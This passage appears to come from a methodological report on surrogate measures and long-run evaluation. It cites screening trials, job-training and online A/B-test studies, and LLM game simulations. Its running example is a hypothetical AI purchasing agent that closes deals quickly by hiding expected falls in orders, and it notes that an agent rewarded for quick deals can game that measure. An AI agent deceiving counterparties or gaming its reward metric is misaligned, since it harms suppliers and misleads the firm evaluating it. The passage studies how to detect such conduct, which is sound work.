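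Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, which come sooner than deaths. This works only if screening doesn't change the risk of death among women who have such a diagnosis or among women who don't, though it may change how many women receive one. The definition of "advanced" therefore has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet.

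For purchasing agents, the "treatment" is the choice of agent, the early measure might be how the first deal went, and the late outcome might be whether the supplier renews. Prentice's condition then requires that if the honest agent A and the misleading agent B get first deals that look alike, their suppliers are equally likely to renew. The condition fails if "look alike" covers only price and speed, because a deal built on a false forecast can match an honest one on both.

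Whether a surrogate works also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a useful surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower it, but is unlikely to be useful for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a measure that works for comparing agents that differ in patience may fail for agents that differ in honesty.

An early part of the late outcome is also a surrogate. Prentice considers deaths in the first two years of a trial as a stand-in for all deaths, and finds that this requires only that the death rate after the second year not depend on the treatment. Similarly, a buyer's gain in the first three months could stand in for its gain over two years if the later gains didn't depend on the agent. With A and B they depend on it heavily, because B's gains fall once its supplier finds out.

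### Combining early measures into an index

One early measure rarely captures every way a treatment can affect the late outcome, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. Their method needs old records that contain the early measures and the late outcome, and a new experiment that contains the treatment and the early measures but is too recent for the late outcome.

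1. In the old records, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures.
2. In the experiment, apply the formula to each case, which gives every case a predicted late outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

If the formula is a weighted sum, the estimate is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight.

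The estimate is right under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that no hidden factor influenced both who got the treatment and their outcomes. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition. Comparability means that the same early results lead to the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the old records. We can't tell from the two data sets whether these assumptions hold, because the records don't include who had which treatment and the experiment has no late outcomes yet.

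Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s with nine years of results. They treated Riverside county, with 5,445 people in its randomised trial, as the new experiment and 13,725 people in three other places as the old records. The programme actually raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over the nine years. The table compares the index with the simpler approach of assuming that the effect seen so far will last.

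| Quarters of data | Effect seen so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple approach's estimate was nearly twice the true effect. After one quarter, the simple approach was closer, but only because its rising estimate happened to be near the true effect at that point.

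Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions. With three or fewer quarters of data, surrogacy failed, because the programme still affected long-run employment among people with the same early results. With six quarters, they no longer found this evidence against surrogacy. Comparability still failed at six quarters, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early history. The index came close anyway, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from one programme how often that happens. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the precision comes largely from that assumption.

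### Checks in online experiments

Online platforms run thousands of randomised tests of small changes each year, most lasting a few weeks, so these companies have the most practice at predicting late results from early ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index built from 14 days of data with the results at day 63 in 200 tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms. The index and the day-63 results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time.

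That figure makes the index look better than it is. About 79 per cent of the two-month results showed no clear effect, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed 79 per cent of the time. More informatively, the two-month results supported 79 per cent of the changes the index would have launched, and the index found 65 per cent of the changes worth launching. It never favoured a change that the two-month results showed to be harmful. But the late outcome was a daily average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22 per cent of what the index had to predict.

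Netflix has also used past tests to choose its early measures. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), it used 123 old tests to estimate what it would have gained by following each candidate measure, then adopted a new one and had since computed it for 257 tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a reason to choose early measures carefully. From the second month on, a surrogate index matched the measured effect on 18 months of revenue. When the researchers instead chose a policy for treating customers based directly on one to six months of revenue, it did not detectably beat existing practice.

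Early and late results seldom point in opposite directions. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider such reversals a common problem. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The experts thought that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. They said reversals are more likely with some kinds of change, including changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some price tests.

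| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than without the change |
| Facebook dropped some quality rules from the ranking of posts, including one against clickbait | After a month, more activity by most measures | After two years, less activity |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 per cent | After three months, watch time was up |

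In each case, something that got more out of people at first made them less willing to come back, and agent B has the same effect on its supplier. Honesty is one of the main ways agents differ, so the low overall rate of reversals is little reassurance to a firm comparing agents.

Even when an effect keeps the same direction over time, its size can change a great deal. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in the same nine groups for 21 months. Each group heard a different amount of advertising. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

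In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They propose learning from past experiments instead of past customers, with each completed long experiment as a single case. Their formula uses only the past experiments that most resemble the new one to predict its effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days. This predicted better than the other methods they tried, but it needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and usually far more. A firm that has changed its purchasing agent three times has only three cases, though a marketplace that hosts thousands of agents might have enough.

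### A quick deal that does not last

An invented example shows how an index can get the direction wrong. A firm's records cover years of packaging deals by agents like A. Deals that closed quickly led to renewal 70 per cent of the time, and other deals 50 per cent. Agent A closes 40 per cent of its deals quickly, so its renewal rate is

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 per cent.

The firm tries agent B, which closes 60 per cent of its deals quickly. The index predicts

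0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 per cent,

an improvement of four points. But B closes quickly by hiding its expected fall in orders, so the supplier has fewer questions to ask. B's quick deals renew at 45 per cent and its other deals at the usual 50. The true rate is

0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 50 = 47 per cent,

eleven points worse than A's.

Every figure the firm used was accurate. Surrogacy failed because the renewal rate of quick deals depends on whether A or B made them. Comparability also failed, because if each agent makes 100 deals, 55 of their combined 100 quick deals renew, rather than the 70 expected from the records.

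Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements may go along with purchases, so clicks look like a fair stand-in for sales until somebody tests a clickbait advertisement. They recommend using several early measures, such as clicks and time spent on the website. The firm could add whether the first three months' orders matched the forecast, but this only helps if the records already include some deals with false forecasts. If agents like A never made such deals, the records can't show how often those deals renew, though a formula fitted to the records will still produce an estimate.

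An index can also mislead when nobody hides anything. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal customers much more active and wavering customers slightly less so, which can raise overall activity while more people leave. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 suppliers are loyal and renew 95 per cent of the time however their deals go. The other 20 are wavering and renew 60 per cent of the time after a quick deal and 20 per cent after a slow one. The old agent closes half its deals with each group quickly. The new one closes 70 per cent quickly with the loyal suppliers and 40 per cent with the wavering ones. The share of quick deals rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and the index predicts that renewals will rise from 84 to 85.1 per cent, but they fall to 83.2 per cent. Here the firm can fix the index by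 adding what it already knew about each supplier to the formula.

The firm can also work out in advance how wrong the index can be before the decision changes. B matches A's 58 per cent if its quick deals renew at 63.3 per cent, since 0.6 × 63.3 + 0.4 × 50 = 58. The rate in the records is 70 per cent, so the decision would change if B's actual rate were about seven points lower.

A large gap can be found by following only a few relationships. If the historical rate is well established at 70 per cent and B's true rate is 45, following about 28 of B's quick deals through to renewal gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that even a few long experiments are valuable for testing an index, although building one from experiments takes many more. They also agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same class as those used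 to build it, and one of them described how people can break it on purpose. If activity at 7 days has been correlated with activity at 60 days, a team can raise the first by sending a notification every seventh day without improving the second. An agent rewarded for quick deals can similarly make more of them without making renewal more likely.

### Measuring more than once

A single late measurement can mislead as badly as an early one, for instance if it is taken at the crossing point, where A and B have earned the same total. Measuring at several points shows how an effect changes over time. Sigerson and colleagues' experts reported that when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users reaches half its final size after about a month. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a seven-day test measures about 15 per cent of the final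 effect and a three-month test about 88 per cent. With two or three points on such a curve, a researcher can estimate where it will level off.

Measurements are better placed around events that could change the result, such as the first invoices, the first comparison of orders with forecasts, and each renewal. Detection does not follow a smooth curve, so a line fitted to B's lead over A before the supplier notices would predict that the lead grows indefinitely. More measurements also raise the chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk, have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one, so a study should name its deciding measurement before it starts.

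The agents may also change between measurements. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long experiments test a treatment that its developers keep updating, so the final result reflects the whole sequence of versions. If B's owner rewrites B's instructions in the eighth month, a good result at month 24 may be due to the new instructions.

### Simulated months

Two AI agents can work through 24 monthly deals in minutes. For *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran 1,855 games between seven models in about 60 hours for about $80, or roughly two minutes and four cents a game. There were five kinds of game, including 15-round prisoner's dilemmas.

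The first thing a simulation loses is a realistic detection lag. In a real relationship, the supplier finds out about a false forecast when the orders fail to arrive, somebody compares them with the plan, and somebody else decides that it was not bad luck. In a simulation, the tester sets the lag. If it is three rounds, A is ahead from the seventh round, but if it is twelve, A has only drawn level by the 24th. The tester's choice of lag therefore determines the result that the study was meant to find.

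Simulated months also leave out events such as glue failing in damp weather, a buyer changing jobs or the price of cardboard rising. In a short simulation, an agent may have access to every earlier message, while a working agent may have only its notes. The models in Liu and colleagues' games changed so much with the length of the visible record that this difference alone could reverse a ranking.

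Software faults can look like a breakdown in cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In the recorded data, cooperation seemed to fall to 76 per cent as the games went on, but among the real answers it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent. A tester who relied on the records would have reported a gradual breakdown that came largely from one parser setting.

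Simulation is still useful for questions its assumptions don't already answer, such as how a supplier's agent responds once it knows about a false forecast, and whether B stops. The firm can take the lag from past disputes by counting the months between a misleading statement and the first complaint, then run the simulation with the whole range of lags it finds.

### What the agents know about the end

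A study's horizon is how long it observes, and an agent's horizon is how far ahead it plans. What testers tell agents about the study's horizon can change how far ahead the agents plan. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun wrote that games lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15 and that the players knew the upper limit. They corrected this after checking the program and the transcripts, when they found that every game had run for exactly 15 rounds. The agents saw the number of the current round but no information about when the game would end.

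Those descriptions lead to different predictions. With a known maximum, the 15th round is certainly the last if the game gets that far, so both players should defect in it. That leaves no later cooperation to protect in the 14th round, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With this kind of random length, the chance of another round also falls, from 8 in 9 after the seventh round to 1 in 2 after the 14th. When players know nothing about the end, cooperation can be rational if they think another round is likely enough. Under the first description, agents that cooperate about nine times in ten up to the last round depart sharply from rational play. Under the conditions the agents actually faced, their cooperation is unremarkable, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the benchmark.

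It is better for testers to tell agents the true chance of another deal, and to set it close to the chance in the real relationships, which was about 0.93 a month in the earlier example of 100 relationships. If testers hide the end, as they did by accident, each agent plans around its own guess of how long the dealings will last, and two models that differ only in their guesses will seem to differ in cooperativeness. Announcing a fixed end is even worse for this purpose, since it invites defection in the last round.

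With a continuation probability of 0.93, only about 19 per cent of relationships reach a 24th deal, so a tester who wants 100 that do must start about 530. Experimental economists avoid this by drawing the final round in advance and keeping it secret. The agents play all 24 rounds and learn afterwards in which round the relationship "ended", and only the gains up to that round count. The tester can therefore tell the agents the true odds and still observe all 24 rounds. A study should also publish the exact text that the agents received, because a prompt can differ from its description, as it did here.

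### Models that retire before the results

Another difficulty with calendar time is that the model may no longer be available when the late outcome arrives. The table gives the date in each model's official name, which is close to its release date, and the date its provider ends access. It draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page.

| Model | Date in its name | Access ends | Time available |
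|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12½ months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months |

Of these five, only GPT-4o mini would have lasted through a 24-month study that started on its release date. The providers promise little more for new models. Anthropic guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 until 9 November 2027, so a twelve-month study that begins in December 2026 would outlast the guarantee. The notice periods, at least 60 days from Anthropic and usually six months from OpenAI, are long enough for a firm to switch models but not to finish a study. Firms that train their own version of an OpenAI model lose it when OpenAI retires the base model. Anthropic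 lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the drawbacks of retiring models.

Owners may replace a model long before they have to. GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. A firm that adopted every new version at that pace would use about fifteen models during a two-year relationship with a supplier.

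A tester can avoid losing access to a model when it is retired by using open-weight models, like the 41 in Kumar and colleagues' study, since nobody can withdraw a file that the tester has already downloaded. When other models are replaced, early stand-ins become both more necessary and less safe. The firm can't wait for late outcomes, so it has to predict them using a formula derived from older models, which may have closed deals quickly for different reasons than the new model does. Each upgrade therefore puts the comparability assumption at risk.

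It may therefore make more sense to validate the firm's procedure than any one model. The firm would keep using the same early test to choose each new version, and check every year whether the versions that scored higher went on to have better relationships. Individual models would be replaced, but the test would stay in use long enough for the firm to learn whether it picks good ones.

### A study plan for the two purchasing agents

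Suppose the firm buys from 200 suppliers on yearly contracts. It randomly assigns 100 to agent A and 100 to agent B, so that neither gets the easier suppliers. It runs both agents on an open-weight model and freezes their instructions. The early measure is whether the first deal closed quickly. The late outcome is whether the supplier has renewed twice by month 24, which is also what the 70 and 50 per cent in the old records measure. Before the first deal, the firm writes down the index's predictions of 58 renewals for A and 62 for B.

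| When | What to record | What would cast doubt on the early measure |
|---|---|---|
| First deal | Whether there was a deal and how fast it closed, the price against the market, the forecast given to the supplier, the supplier's rating of the negotiation, and every message | Quick deals in which the agent said less about its future orders |
| Month 3 | Orders against forecast, late payments, and the month's gain on each side | Larger gaps between orders and forecast in B's quick deals than in A's |
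| Month 12 | The month's gain on each side, quality and delivery times, signs of padded quotes, the first renewal, and the outside offer at which the supplier would leave | Equal running totals but a lower monthly gain for B |
| Month 24 | The second renewal, the reason for every ending, purchases of packaging from other suppliers, and total gains on both sides | Fewer renewals from B's quick deals than from A's |

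The survival calculation described earlier includes relationships that are still running when records stop, or that end because the firm no longer needs boxes, but does not count them as failures. The firm should also keep the messages from the first deal, so that if it finds concealment at month 12, it can check them for early signs.

The deciding comparison is among quick deals, of which B should have about 60. At the break-even rate of 63.3 per cent, about 38 would renew. The firm can state beforehand that it will reject quick closing as a stand-in if 30 or fewer renew, because a result that low would be unlikely if B were breaking even. The study has about an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result if the true renewal rate is 45 per cent, and less than a one in a thousand chance if B's quick deals are as good as those in the records.

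A's 40 quick deals are a check against a different mistake. About 28 of them, or 70 per cent, should renew. If both agents' quick deals renew much less often than that, a change in the market is the more likely cause, and the index may still be right about the difference between the agents even though it is wrong about both levels.

The overall renewal rates are a weaker test. Detecting the difference between 47 and 58 per cent takes about 320 suppliers for each agent, and few firms have that many for one product. A study of 200 could easily miss the harm if it looked only at the totals.

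The firm may not keep B running until month 24, and it shouldn't if the month 3 records show that B gave false forecasts. In that case, it should stop B, tell the suppliers and record those relationships as harmed by the agent. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually end experiments with very large effects early, so the long-run evidence contains mostly mild cases. In a later study that left out the stopped agents, quick closing would appear to predict renewal quite well.

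If B's quick deals do renew at 70 per cent, the result supports the early measure only for this pair of agents, and choosing at random would have picked the better agent half the time. Before using quick closing to choose its next agent, the firm would need the same result from more pairs, including at least one with an agent it knows conceals things.
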